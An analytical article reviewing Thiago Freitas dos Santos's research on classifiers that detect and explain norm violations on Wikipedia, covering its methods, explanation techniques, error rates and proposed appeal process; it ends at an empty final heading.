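# Thiago Freitas dos Santos on explaining norm violations to community members

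## What the system does and what its explanations are for

Thiago Freitas dos Santos is a computer scientist who built software that learns what an online community counts as a violation of its norms and shows members which parts of an action led the software to classify it as a violation. The work is part of research on normative systems, which set norms for a group of people or software agents and act on violations. Its running example is Wikipedia, whose norms cover writing style, the removal of content, edit wars and hate speech. In this example, an action is an attempt to edit an article. A flag is the system's decision that an action violates a norm, and a community member is anyone who takes part, whether by writing a flagged edit or by judging it.

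Freitas dos Santos did this work as a doctoral student at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (IIIA-CSIC) in Barcelona. Nardine Osman and Marco Schorlemmer supervised it and co-wrote every paper on the subject. The work began in 2021 with a workshop paper on vandalism in Wikipedia, which already had the aim of telling violators which features of their edit broke the norm. Its classifier was a logistic model tree, a decision tree with a small regression model at the end of each branch. *Ensemble and Incremental Learning for Norm Violation Detection* (Freitas dos Santos, Osman and Schorlemmer, 2022) instead used a group of neural networks that keeps training as new edits arrive. *A multi-scenario approach to continuously learn and understand norm violations* (Freitas dos Santos, Osman and Schorlemmer, 2023) added models that take the text of an edit as input. Stephen Cranefield and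 Bastin Tony Roy Savarimuthu, who supervised a research visit to New Zealand, also co-wrote *Cross-community Adapter Learning (CAL) to Understand the Evolving Meanings of Norm Violation* (2023), which uses data from other communities to help one that has few labelled examples.

Freitas dos Santos brought these strands together in a doctoral thesis, *A Multi-Scenario Approach to Continuously Learn and Understand the Evolution of Norm Violations* (5 February 2024). The thesis ends with a study of 114 people, which Freitas dos Santos, Osman and Schorlemmer also published separately as *Can Interpretability Layouts Influence Human Perception of Offensive Sentences?* (2024). The dblp page *Thiago Freitas dos Santos* lists one more item from 2024, an article in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* on learning and understanding norm violations. Freitas dos Santos seems to have published nothing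 further on the subject. Another author page, also titled *Thiago Freitas dos Santos*, has entries up to October 2025, and the two from that year are about teenagers' ideas of robots and conversations with hyper-realistic robots.

### Norms that members read differently

Members of a community can agree on the wording of a norm and still disagree about what breaks it. Freitas dos Santos and colleagues give the example of hate speech in their 2022 paper, where they note that two people, or a person and a software agent, may differ on what characterises it. Views also change over time, for instance on what response time is acceptable. In the thesis, Freitas dos Santos describes how a community's view of the N-word may change as more African American members join and begin to greet one another with it. A system that kept blocking every use would then enforce a view the community no longer held.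 A community may also ban terms it used to accept, or need a new class of violation when people direct hate speech at a new target. Communities also differ from one another, so a model trained on one applies that community's view when it is used in another.

Such change is called concept drift, and Freitas dos Santos and colleagues define it with probabilities in their 2023 journal paper. Let X stand for the features of an action and y for its label, 1 for a violation and 0 for regular behaviour. Drift has occurred between an earlier time u and the present time t if P_t(X, y) ≠ P_u(X, y), that is, if the joint distribution of features and labels has changed. This definition is broad enough to include a wave of vandalism, which would raise the share of actions that are violations even if nobody had changed their mind about the norm. They therefore single out "real" concept drift, which corresponds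 to a community changing its view. It is a change in p(y | X), meaning that an action with the same features now has a different chance of counting as a violation.

The authors argue that earlier detectors for Wikipedia, Reddit and software-engineering forums could not follow such a change because they could not be updated continuously. Their own systems use incremental learning. The model trains on small blocks of recent actions, or in some versions on one action at a time, and the system then discards the data. It does this both to save storage and because old examples may reflect an outdated view of the norm.

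### From an edit to a decision

The journal paper and the thesis describe the same workflow. The model first learns to detect violations from an initial block of labelled actions. The system then monitors every new action in the community and converts it into input for the model. This input is either a set of features, which are measured properties of the edit such as the number of profane words, or the text itself, possibly after a clean-up that corrects misspellings and removes symbols. How much to clean depends on the norm. Correcting the spelling helps to catch hate speech, because people who post slurs often disguise them to get past filters, but it would remove evidence of a violation if the norm were about writing style.

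If the model classifies an action as a violation, the system rejects it before the rest of the community sees it, then tells the action's author that it was blocked and which features or words were associated with the violation. Otherwise, the edit goes through. Members can give feedback in either case, which in this work means judging that the system wrongly flagged an action or wrongly let one through. The system uses that judgement as a new label in later training.

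Any member can read an edit that went through and object to it. A blocked edit is at first visible only to the person who made it, who has an obvious interest in calling the flag mistaken. Good feedback on wrong flags therefore depends on bringing in other members. The authors plan to do this by showing them the explanation too, as part of a future process in which members argue about the norm.

All of this describes how the system is designed to work when deployed. The experiments used a stored collection of Wikipedia edits and simulated feedback.

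Freitas dos Santos built three versions of the learning component. Feedback-Driven Adaptive Learning (FeDAL) works on sets of features and uses an ensemble of small neural networks that vote on each edit. Language Model Adaptive Learning (LaMAL) works on text. It adapts a pre-trained language model to the task and can assign an edit to several classes of violation at once, but someone has to fix the list of classes in advance. Cross-Community Adapter Learning (CAL) removes that restriction by leaving the language model unchanged and training a small additional network, called an adapter, for each class, so a new kind of violation needs only a new adapter. In all three versions, an explanation consists of relevance scores, which measure how much each feature or word pushed the model towards or away from flagging the edit.

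### Four purposes

The explanation that accompanies a flag is local, meaning that it explains one decision rather than how the model behaves in general, as a global explanation would. In the journal paper, Freitas dos Santos and colleagues concentrated on local explanations because their main goal at that stage was to inform members about the violation in a specific text.

Explanations have four purposes in the thesis. First, they should show members what the model has learned about the behaviour their community rejects. Second, they help engineers debug the model and notice when it gives weight to something the community does not consider part of the offence. Third, people can compare explanations over time, or between communities, to track how views of a norm change, which Freitas dos Santos calls a key contribution of the work. Fourth, explanations can prepare members to give collective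 feedback, a process he leaves for the future. Members who think the model's version of their norm differs from their own could together give feedback on the actions it misjudged. If they disagree strongly among themselves, they could use the explanations to debate the matter and settle on a common answer.

A single kind of explanation will not serve all of these purposes equally well. A member who contests a flag needs an explanation of one edit, while tracking a community's views requires adding up scores across many edits. Even when the aim is transparency, a local explanation shows what the model has learned, and it reflects the community's view only as far as the model has learned that view correctly. A member who trusts it too much could mistake a quirk of the training data for a rule.

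Freitas dos Santos and colleagues plan to use collective feedback because they want people "to be in control of defining the meaning of their community norms", as they write in a footnote to the journal paper. They expect members to reach agreement through deliberation and argument. They had made a similar point about training data in the 2022 paper, where they treat members' feedback as the ground truth about what a violation is and hold that the system has to adapt to its users.

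Those two positions are compatible only if the deliberation actually takes place. The problem starts because members interpret norms differently, and two of them may well give opposite labels to the same edit. The basic model of a violation allows only one label per action, violation or regular, so the disagreement has to be resolved. Without deliberation, the label would probably depend on who responded.

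### The Wikipedia data and its labels

The main dataset contains 32,439 Wikipedia edits, of which 2,394 are vandalism and 30,045 are regular. The labels come from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and at least three workers judged whether each edit violated the norm against vandalism. Wikipedia is enormous, but this labelled set is fairly small, so Freitas dos Santos can use it as a test case for the new or little-documented communities that the thesis is meant to help.

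Vandalism makes up about 7% of the edits, so a model that accepted every edit would be right about 93% of the time but catch no vandalism. To counter this imbalance, the ensemble method divides the regular edits into separate portions, each about as large as the set of vandalism edits, and trains one network on each portion together with all of the vandalism. For this dataset, that makes about twelve networks, which classify each edit by majority vote.

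The Mechanical Turk labels separate vandalism from regular edits but don't include reasons. For the work on text, one author, identified in the thesis as Freitas dos Santos, reviewed the vandalism and sorted 639 edits that amounted to hate speech into six classes.

| Class | What it covers | Edits |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual Harassment | Sexual insinuations and harassment | 233 |
| Insult and Ableism | Insults to people in general and to people with disabilities | 212 |
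| Swear | Foul language | 126 |
| LGBTQIA+ Attack | Insults over sexual orientation or gender identity | 109 |
| Misogyny | Attacks on women | 56 |
| Racism | Discrimination over ethnicity | 32 |

The counts add up to more than 639 because an edit can belong to several classes. The journal paper's experiment on telling hate speech from regular text uses these 639 edits and the 30,045 regular ones but leaves out the other 1,755 cases of vandalism, so hate speech makes up only about 2% of the data.

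These labels stand in for the community's own view. The Mechanical Turk workers were paid for their judgements, whatever their connection with Wikipedia, and no group of Wikipedia editors deliberated over the six classes. *Cross-community Adapter Learning (CAL) to Understand the Evolving Meanings of Norm Violation* states that one of its authors "assumes the role of community members", and in the journal paper Freitas dos Santos and colleagues acknowledge that the annotation introduces their own view of what a violation is. They defend this by saying that they set out to build a framework that can adapt to whatever view a community holds.

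This is a reasonable defence of the learning method, since the training procedure is the same whoever supplies the labels. It is a weaker defence of any claim about what Wikipedia's members think. A list of the words that mark an edit as misogynistic, if it comes from this dataset, depends on how one researcher sorted 56 edits. The Swear class raises a similar problem. Communities differ on questions such as whether foul language aimed at nobody in particular is hate speech, and here one person decided that for all 126 edits.

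## How the system explains a flag

A member can learn from an explanation which words led to the flag only if the model works with the text rather than with features.

### Weights, values and a taxonomy

For the earliest version, Freitas dos Santos, Osman and Schorlemmer (2021), in *Learning for Detecting Norm Violation in Online Communities*, chose a logistic model tree because people can follow how it reaches a decision. The tree they trained on the Wikipedia data has four branching points, each of which compares a feature of the edit with a threshold, and five end points. Each end point has its own regression formula:

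ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability that the edit is vandalism, each x is the value of a feature, and each β is the weight the model has learned for that feature. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds. Each feature adds its weight times its value to this logarithm, and the system uses that product to measure the feature's influence.

The system sets aside features that lowered the odds. K-means, an algorithm that groups similar values together, then splits the rest into a high group and a low group. The system looks up the high group in a hand-built taxonomy of 61 features, whose main headings are the user's direct actions, the user's profile, the page's history and past reversions. The member sees the branches that contain the influential features and a short description.

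The paper's example is an edit that added " i like man!!" to the article on asteroids. For each of the three features that K-means picked out, the paper gives the feature's value and the product of that value and its weight. Dividing the product by the value gives the weight.

| Feature | Value | Weight | Contribution | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiTrust score | 0.731 | 1.48 | 1.083 | 2.95 |
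| Record of editors from the same country | 0.155 | 5.80 | 0.900 | 2.46 |
| Share of letters in the added text | 0.615 | 1.18 | 0.726 | 2.07 |

The next-largest contribution was 0.157, so the cut between the two groups is reasonable. The last column follows from the formula, because adding 0.900 to the logarithm of the odds multiplies the odds by e^0.900, or about 2.46. If everything else about an edit gave it a 20% chance of being vandalism (odds of 1 to 4), this feature would raise the chance to about 38%. Together the three features multiply the odds by about 15.

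Freitas dos Santos and colleagues wanted this information to let members change their action to fit the community's understanding of the norm, but this editor could do little with it. WikiTrust is a separate tool that estimates how far Wikipedia content can be trusted, and its score is listed in the taxonomy under the page's history. The editor also can't change how other people from the same country have behaved. In the thesis, Freitas dos Santos describes the country feature as a measure of the user's own past behaviour, which would be fairer, but its name in the dataset, HIST_REP_COUNTRY, suggests that the earlier description is correct. If so, the past behaviour of other people from the editor's country more than doubled the odds of a flag.

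That leaves the share of letters, which the editor does control. Counting spaces, eight of the 13 characters in the added text are letters. The weight is positive, so a higher share of letters makes a flag more likely. But ordinary prose consists mostly of letters. "The asteroid belt lies between Mars and Jupiter." has 40 letters in 48 characters, which would contribute 0.98 under the same formula, more than the vandalism's 0.726. The editor could also halve the vandalism's contribution, to 0.363, by typing 13 more exclamation marks.

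This happens because the method measures each contribution against zero, which here means a text with no letters. Multiplying the weight by the difference from an average edit would show what was unusual about this one. Using zero may also help explain why the share of letters repeatedly came up as a relevant feature in flagged edits.

Other edits would probably produce more useful explanations, since the 61 features include measures of profanity and of the wiki markup added or removed. The products also show exactly how much each feature added to the formula, although the member does not see which features counted in the edit's favour or how the tree chose that formula. The explanation of the asteroid edit is accurate but omits the fact that the remark has nothing to do with asteroids.

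### Scores for single words

The feature-based system later switched to an ensemble of neural networks, which lack readable weights, and to an explanation method called LIME. The two text-based versions, LaMAL and CAL, use Integrated Gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced in 2017.

A language model first turns each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers. Integrated Gradients compares the real sentence with a baseline in which all of these numbers are zero. It moves from the baseline to the sentence along a straight line and measures, at each point, how strongly the model's output responds to a small change in each input. The score for input i is

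IG_i = (x_i − b_i) × ∫₀¹ [∂M(b + α(x − b)) / ∂x_i] dα

where M is the model's output, x the real input, b the baseline, and α the position on the line between them. In practice, the software replaces the integral with an average over a limited number of points. Freitas dos Santos and colleagues cite a recommendation of about 20 to 300.

A toy model with two words illustrates the formula. Let x₁ and x₂ be 1 if the corresponding word is present and 0 if not, and let M = x₁ · x₂ be the output, so that the model flags the sentence only when both words appear. On the straight path from the baseline (0, 0) to the sentence (1, 1), both inputs equal α, which runs from 0 to 1. The sensitivity of M to the first word is x₂, which equals α on this path and averages 0.5, so the first word scores 0.5. By symmetry, so does the second. The scores add up to 1, the difference between the outputs for the sentence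 and the baseline.

In a different model, M = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, each word adds 0.5 to the output on its own. Integrated Gradients again gives each word 0.5, but deleting one word lowers the output to zero in the first model and only to 0.5 in the second. The member would see the same highlighting in both cases and could not tell whether the words offend separately or only together.

Much hateful language depends on how words are combined. A sentence that tells women to stay in the kitchen can be offensive even if none of its words is offensive on its own. If the system highlighted "women" and "kitchen", the person who wrote it might conclude that the community had banned those words. Someone who already understood the insult would interpret the highlighting correctly, but that person needs an explanation least.

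In the displays that Freitas dos Santos and colleagues built, green shading marks words that pushed the model towards a class of violation, and red marks words that pushed it away. They compared two language models on the same edits, RoBERTa, which has about 125 million parameters, and DistilBERT, which has 66 million. In one edit, the word "man" counted towards swearing for RoBERTa but was neutral for DistilBERT. The researchers attribute such differences partly to the models' designs and partly to how they divide up text. For example, DistilBERT splits "nerd" into "ne" and "rd", while RoBERTa keeps it whole. The two models did not differ significantly in how many swearing edits they caught, so a member could get the same decision from either model but a different explanation.

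### Lists of words for a whole dataset

To summarise what counts as a violation in a community, the system adds up each word's scores over all its occurrences and ranks the words for each class. For swearing, the DistilBERT and RoBERTa lists differed on six of the top 20 words. The lists also contained "307" and "s", which did not fit the authors' own idea of swearing. Freitas dos Santos and colleagues present this as an advantage, since such entries can help members notice when a model follows faulty logic. The lists seem well suited to that purpose, because members need no knowledge of machine learning to see that "307" is not a swear word and object to it.

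However, the lists describe the norm with a bias towards common words. Suppose one word occurs 40 times with an average score of 0.1 and another occurs three times with an average of 0.9. The first gets a total of 4.0 and the second 2.7, although the second word has nine times as much influence on average each time it appears. The lists give each word's frequency next to its total, so a reader can work out the average. A sum can also hide a word whose effect depends on context, because positive scores in some sentences cancel negative scores in others.

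The scores also depend on the choice of sentences, and the authors used only edits labelled as hate speech. In the list for hate speech in general, the top word for DistilBERT was "gay", a word that people also commonly use to describe themselves. The calculation left out its harmless uses elsewhere on Wikipedia, so they could not lower the total. The authors caution that the sums summarise local explanations and are not a global interpretation of the model.

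### Comparing communities

CAL uses the same sums to compare communities. For each class of violation, it trains an adapter, a small add-on network, on data from outside Wikipedia. It then continues the training on Wikipedia edits and compares the word scores before and after. The outside examples of swearing came from a software-engineering community on Slack, and the examples of insults and sexual harassment came from ConvAbuse, a collection of abuse that people directed at chatbots. Examples of the other three classes came from a dataset that people and models generated together to train hate-speech detectors.

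*Cross-community Adapter Learning (CAL) to Understand the Evolving Meanings of Norm Violation* reports how well the adapters classified Wikipedia edits under each form of training. The F1 score in the table ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses edits that belong to a class or wrongly assigns other edits to it.

| Class | Outside data only | Wikipedia only | Outside data, then Wikipedia |
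|---|---|---|---|
| Swear | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Insult and Ableism | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Sexual Harassment | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Racism | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| LGBTQIA+ Attack | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Misogyny | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.79 |

Outside data helped most with misogyny, one of the two rarest classes in the Wikipedia data. The improvement in F1 over training on Wikipedia alone was statistically significant for four classes, but not for sexual harassment (p = 0.083) or racism (p = 0.084). For racism, however, the paper mentions only precision as an exception.

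The word scores help to explain why the adapter did so badly on Wikipedia edits when it was trained only on outside data. In the Slack data, "gay", "penis" and "sex" had high scores for swearing, so the adapter wrongly classified Wikipedia edits containing them as swearing. After further training on Wikipedia data, "gay" became more relevant to attacks on LGBTQIA+ people, while "sex" and several vulgar words lost relevance, and some scores became negative.

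The evidence does not justify the authors' interpretation of such shifts as differences in what the communities regard as a violation. People who abuse a chatbot write about different things from people who vandalise an encyclopedia, so the word scores would differ even if both communities agreed on every norm. The negative scores also have a simpler explanation. CAL trains each adapter on edits from one class and an equal number from the other classes of violation, so a sexual term counts against classifying an edit as an LGBTQIA+ attack when the term is more typical of sexual harassment. A negative score therefore does not suggest that the community finds the term acceptable.

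### What moved the classifier and why the norm forbids the act

In a footnote, Freitas dos Santos and colleagues define the features or words of an action as "the elements that indicate the meaning of a violation". This definition doesn't distinguish between two things a member might want to know, the cause of the flag (what in the input led the classifier to flag the action) and its justification (why the norm forbids the action). For the asteroid edit, the causes included a trust score and the record of other editors. The justification would be that a joke about liking "man" doesn't belong in an article on asteroids and wastes the time of whoever removes it.

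The cause of a flag can differ from its justification. A classifier may flag a hateful edit because it contains the number "307", so the flag is justified but its cause is absurd. It may also respond to the same word that members would have pointed to, but in a sentence that quotes the word to criticise it. The cause then looks sensible, but the flag is not justified.

Members who want to avoid repeating a violation need the justification for a flag, since a person who knows only that one word scored highly may replace it with a synonym. Those who want to correct the model need to know what caused the flag. Either may help members dispute a flag: they can argue that the edit breaks no norm, or that the system relied on something it should have ignored, such as the editor's country. Freitas dos Santos built explanations of causes and left justifications to a future discussion among members.

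Park, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2021) took another approach in *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations*, giving their model the text of the community's rule along with the comment. They collected about 20,000 Reddit comments that moderators had removed while citing a rule, and about 32,000 comments from the same discussions that had stayed up. They trained the model on matching pairs, which joined a removed comment to the rule it broke, and on mismatched pairs, which joined a rule to a comment that had stayed up, or a removed comment to a different rule of the same community.

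The system tests a new comment by pairing it with each of the community's rules in turn. It can then notify the user that "the comment has breached our community's Rule 2: No Racial Slurs". Park and colleagues expect the method to extend to rules that were not in the model's training data, because it takes any rule text as input. Some of their findings also suggest why it matters which rule a comment broke. Only 55% of the removed comments broke rules on incivility or hate speech, and communities could remove the same insult under different rules. For example, a moderator in a World of Warcraft forum, which had no separate rule on harassment, removed an insult under a rule on civility.

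A rule comes closer to justifying the flag and gives the user something to dispute. But a rule such as "Be civil" does not show which part of the comment was uncivil, and members may disagree about that. The method also needs written rules, whereas Freitas dos Santos's systems learn from examples and can adapt when a community's views change but the wording of its norms does not. Even when the rule number is correct, the model may not have matched the comment to the rule for a good reason. A notice that gave both the rule and the highlighted words would probably serve members better than either alone.

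### Whether the scores can be trusted

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes part of this idea testable by requiring the scores to predict what happens when someone changes the input or the model's internal state. The toy model with two words fails this test if a member takes a score of 0.5 to mean that deleting the word would halve the output, because deleting it removes the whole output. The paper also criticises methods that alter the input, because they use baselines unlike anything in the training data. This objection seems to apply to Integrated Gradients too, since its baseline of zeros doesn't correspond to any real sentence.

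Integrated Gradients is still reasonably well regarded. According to *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026), gradient-based methods are often considered more faithful than those based on attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates words to each other, because they directly track the model's sensitivity to its input. But *DeepFaith* (2025) introduces a method that beat all its rivals, including Integrated Gradients, on two tasks with film reviews and matched the best of them on news articles.

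*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) gives a more specific reason for caution. The study artificially changed each of 116 features inside a language model and compared the effects with the features' attribution scores. In the linear version of the experiment, scores from Integrated Gradients and two related methods had a modest correlation (0.26) with the size of the effect, but practically none (−0.05) with its direction, meaning whether a feature raised or lowered the output. These were internal features, not words, so the numbers do not carry over to highlighted edits, but they raise a doubt about red and green shading, which depends entirely on getting the direction right.

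Researchers commonly check word scores by removing words from a sentence, either the most relevant first or the least relevant first, and seeing how quickly the model's output changes. *Contrast-CAT* (2025) applies both orders to several models, including DistilBERT and RoBERTa, but does not compare Integrated Gradients. Freitas dos Santos and colleagues report no such check in the journal paper or the paper on CAL, though they had the data for one. The check would have shown whether a member who deleted the greenest words could expect the flag to disappear.

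A language model can now also write the explanation itself. Given the norm and the asteroid edit, it could explain in a sentence that the remark is off topic, a kind of reason the word scores leave out. But the explanation may justify the flag well even if the flag had a quite different cause. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* argues that a model's written reasoning fails the test of faithfulness because nothing ties the text to the computation behind the output. A member could test the explanation by removing the fault it describes and submitting the edit again. If the system still blocked the edit, the explanation had left out at least part of what caused the classifier's decision.

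## How a member could contest a flag and correct the model

Members would often have good reason to contest a flag. The decision tree that Freitas dos Santos and colleagues trained in 2021 had a precision of 78.1% on vandalism, so about one flag in five fell on a regular edit. It also caught only 63.8% of the vandalism. The ensembles that replaced it catch much more vandalism, but they also wrongly flag many more regular edits.

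### How many flags would be wrong

For the ensembles, Freitas dos Santos and colleagues give recall in the 2023 journal paper but not precision. A reader can still work out the share of wrong flags from the recalls and the class sizes. The mini-batch version, which trains on blocks of 512 edits, correctly identified 90.75% of the vandalism and 89.71% of the regular edits. Applied to the whole dataset of 2,394 vandalism edits and 30,045 regular ones, these rates give

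correct flags: 0.9075 × 2,394 ≈ 2,173

wrong flags: (1 − 0.8971) × 30,045 ≈ 3,092

Even a 10% error rate on regular edits would mean that about 59% of all flags fall on regular edits, because they outnumber cases of vandalism by more than 12 to 1.

The table applies the reported rates of four models to the data in the same way. The online version of the ensemble trains on one edit at a time. DistilBERT, the smaller of the two language models, detects only hate speech, so its row covers 639 violations.

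| Model | Violations caught | Violations missed | Regular edits flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree (2021) | 1,527 | 867 | 428 | 22% |
| Mini-batch ensemble | 2,173 | 221 | 3,092 | 59% |
| Online ensemble | 2,064 | 330 | 2,112 | 51% |
| DistilBERT, hate speech | 589 | 50 | 162 | 22% |

The mini-batch ensemble would catch about 645 more cases of vandalism than the tree, but it would also wrongly flag about 2,660 more regular edits, roughly four for each extra case. In the thesis, Freitas dos Santos suggests that online communities may want to accept such mistakes because blocking offensive actions may matter more than classifying regular ones correctly. That is plausible for hate speech, but only 639 of the 2,394 vandalism edits are hate speech. Much of the rest is probably closer to the asteroid joke, which any reader could remove in seconds. A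 wrongly blocked edit is harder to correct because readers never see it. DistilBERT's results also suggest that a system aimed at hate speech does not need to make so many mistakes.

### The proposed appeal

In the 2021 design, the system logs each blocked edit so that other members can review it and mark it as a non-violation. The thesis adds a way for an author who disagrees with the reasons given for a flag to ask other members, who see the same reasons, to evaluate the edit. The system keeps the edit labeled as a violation and allows a new label only after the community reaches a consensus.

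Freitas dos Santos leaves both the deliberation and the collection of real feedback to future work. In the 2022 paper, he and his colleagues mention that they are investigating deliberation, but they mean a way for the neural networks to combine their votes. They have built only the last step, in which the model learns from changed labels.

A consensus rule favours the model's original label. One determined objector could keep a wrong flag in place, and if the rule also covered edits that went through, one defender could keep an insult labelled as regular. The workload could also be a problem. On the figures above, the mini-batch ensemble would flag about 162 of every 1,000 edits, 95 of them wrongly. If one in ten of the wrongly flagged authors appealed, members would have to hold nine or ten discussions per 1,000 edits, plus any appeals from actual vandals. The small communities the thesis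 is meant to help may not have enough members for this.

A new label helps the model classify later edits, but the author presumably wants the flagged edit published, so a working appeal would also have to restore it.

### How a new label reaches the model

The mini-batch version collects a full block of edits, then copies the relabelled ones until there are about as many of them as violations. If a block contains 36 violations and members have relabelled four edits, the algorithm copies each of the four until it appears nine times. It adds the copies to the training data, updates the networks and discards the block. Freitas dos Santos and colleagues also considered giving relabelled edits a higher weight, as other methods do, but found that copying led to better recall.

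The online version in the thesis controls how many networks train on each edit. A regular edit normally trains one network, and a violation trains all of them. An edit that members have relabelled as regular trains half of the networks plus one, or seven of the 12. The ensemble decides by majority vote, so the new label could change the outcome. However, the algorithm skips regular edits, including relabelled ones, when it has recently seen too many regular edits, so a member could win an appeal without affecting the model.

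In both versions, feedback is only a label, so an objection to the model's reasons never enters the training data, even if every other member shares it. If the flag was justified and only the reason was bad, there is nothing to relabel, and an engineer would have to remove the offending feature by hand.

### A simulated change of view

Freitas dos Santos and colleagues had no real feedback, so they simulated a community that changes its mind about what counts as vandalism. They split the Wikipedia data into two halves and trained the ensemble on the first. In the second half, they used K-means to sort the 1,197 vandalism edits by similarity into groups of 618, 442, 117 and 20. They then relabelled the group of 618 as regular and continued the training to see whether the ensemble would learn to stop flagging such edits.

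| Measure | Mini-batch | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on relabelled edits | 0.8708 | 0.9277 |
| Vandalism recall before the change | 0.9075 | 0.8622 |
| Vandalism recall after the change | 0.8651 | 0.7792 |

Both versions learned the new view. In a repeat of the test for the thesis, recall on the relabelled edits started close to zero, so the improvement is large. The online version did better on these edits but missed more of the edits that still counted as vandalism. Freitas dos Santos and colleagues attribute both results to the online version's bias towards the larger class. A model that tends to classify edits as regular will do well on edits that have just become regular, whether or not it has learned what distinguishes them.

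The relabelling also reduced violations from about 7.4% of the second half to 3.6%. Given the recalls after the change and the new class sizes, about 80% of the mini-batch version's flags would be wrong, and about 77% of the online version's. A community that became more tolerant would therefore see a larger share of mistaken flags even after the model had adapted, unless someone also made the model flag less readily.

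The test was easier than a real change of view. The simulated members never disagreed, and they relabelled every edit in the group. Freitas dos Santos and colleagues acknowledge that they assume consistent feedback, and the thesis proposes a later experiment in which only some of the similar edits change label. The feedback was also plentiful, at about 20 relabelled edits in every block of 512. K-means had grouped the edits by their features, so the networks could easily detect the change. Real changes may not follow the features as closely. If a community came to accept a slur as a greeting among friends, for example, a count of profane words would not distinguish the greeting from the insult. The test also covers only a norm that becomes looser, so it does not show how quickly the ensemble would learn to block something that the community used to accept.

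### Explanations before and after the change

In the thesis, Freitas dos Santos used LIME to see whether the explanations changed with the labels. LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations, and it works with any classifier because it needs only the inputs and outputs. To explain one edit, it generates altered versions of the edit's features (1,024 in this case) and runs the ensemble on each. It then looks for a simple model, such as a linear formula, that gives similar answers:

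ξ(x) = argmin_g [ L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g) ]

Here x is the edit, f is the ensemble and g is a candidate for the simple model. L measures how badly g reproduces the ensemble's outputs, and π_x gives more weight to altered versions that are closer to the original edit. Ω penalizes complexity, for example the number of features g uses. The weights in the best simple model become the relevance scores. If the ensemble gives an average vandalism probability of 0.8 to altered versions with a certain feature, and 0.5 to otherwise similar versions without it, the feature's score is about 0.3.

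LIME also divides continuous features into ranges. For the share of letters in the added text, the thesis gives four: up to 0.68, 0.68 to 0.72, 0.72 to 0.8, and above 0.8. Using ranges avoids the comparison with zero that distorted the 2021 explanations. The asteroid edit, with a share of 0.615, would fall in the lowest range, and its score would reflect the effect of a low share of letters.

The thesis compares explanations from the repeat of the simulation, which relabelled a group of 555 edits. The clearest change was in NEXT_COMMENT_VAND, a feature that equals 1 if the comment on the next edit to the article refers to vandalism. It equalled 1 for 59% of vandalism edits before the relabelling and 18.8% afterwards. The feature lost relevance in the mini-batch version. In an ensemble retrained on all the old and new data, it began to count against a flag.

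Part of that loss is weak evidence about the model, because the system adds up a feature's scores over all the vandalism edits in the test data, and there were 239 of these before the change and 117 after it. Given the percentages above, about 141 edits had the value 1 before and about 22 after, so the total would have fallen by roughly 84% even if the feature's average score had stayed the same. The change of sign in the retrained ensemble is better evidence, because having fewer edits cannot turn a positive total negative. Explaining the same edits with the old and the new model would have been a fairer comparison.

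A more serious problem is that NEXT_COMMENT_VAND does not yet have a value when the system has to judge a new edit. *Multilingual Vandalism Detection using Language-Independent & Ex Post Facto Evidence* (West and Lee, 2011) describes the features behind this dataset and separates those available immediately from those that depend on later events. The later group includes NEXT_COMMENT_VAND and HASH_REVERTED, which records whether someone restored the article to its earlier version (the paper uses slightly shorter names for both). West and Lee note that such evidence is of no use for "gate-keeping", which means judging an edit the moment someone makes it.

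Freitas dos Santos's system is meant to block edits before publication, so nobody could revert a blocked edit or comment on its removal. The system would have to leave out the features that record these later events or fill in a default. In the retrained ensemble, a default of 0 for NEXT_COMMENT_VAND would tend to count against every new edit, because that value became more relevant to vandalism after the relabelling. The recalls reported for the ensembles may also be higher than such a system would achieve, since the models had evidence that it would lack. The loss need not be large. On English Wikipedia, West and Lee's classifier scored 0.801 with the later evidence and 0.773 without it, on a measure that combines precision and recall and on which random guessing scored 0.074. But it was a different kind of classifier, so the ensembles would need their own test.

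These features would make poor explanations even in a system that reviewed edits after publication. A member who is told that an edit looks like vandalism because somebody removed it as vandalism learns only that another person objected. That person may have been wrong, which is what the member wants to argue. West and Lee also warn that the comment-based feature would be easy for anyone to game, since it depends on keywords in the next editor's comment.

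West and Lee define the country feature as the reputation of the country where the editor is located, not the editor's own record. The feature was one of the two most influential in the online ensemble, and giving an edit a new label would not remove it from the model.

### Whose feedback counts as ground truth

Freitas dos Santos and colleagues hold that members' feedback is the ground truth, so a label that members have changed is correct by definition. This makes sense as a claim about who has authority over a community's norms, but it leaves the system with no independent way to check that feedback.

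According to the thesis, somebody had reverted 96.7% of the edits relabelled in the simulation, and nearly all were followed by a comment about vandalism. The simulated community decided to accept edits that actual Wikipedia editors had removed, and the ensemble learned to let roughly nine in ten of them through. A coordinated group of vandals who relabelled the same edits would produce the same training data, and the test would count the result as a successful adaptation.

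The mini-batch version adds to the risk by the way it copies feedback. If members relabel only one edit in a block with 36 violations, that edit counts 36 times. The feedback in a block has about the same total weight whether members relabel one edit or ten, and regardless of how many members agreed. The system also discards old data, so a community that discovered the manipulation could retrain the model on its earlier labels only if it had kept a separate record.

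Requiring consensus would help here, because a single honest member could stop the relabelling. But it would also make it harder for a minority with a legitimate reason to get a norm relaxed. In the thesis's example of African American members who greet each other with the N-word, any other member could veto a change that would stop the system blocking those greetings. A majority vote would not help these members while they were few, and it would let the majority relabel insults against them as acceptable. The outcome also depends on who counts as a member, and the proposal refers only to community members. Wikipedia's occasional readers, its regular editors and the people whose edits it has blocked could judge the same edit differently.

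The system could train on some of this disagreement instead of having members settle it first. The networks minimise cross-entropy, an error measure that accepts a label of 0.6 as well as 0 or 1, so an edit's label could be the share of members who consider it a violation, perhaps with separate shares for the people targeted by a type of insult. The system could then ask members to decide on edits that score near the middle before blocking them.

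## Whether explanations changed people's judgements

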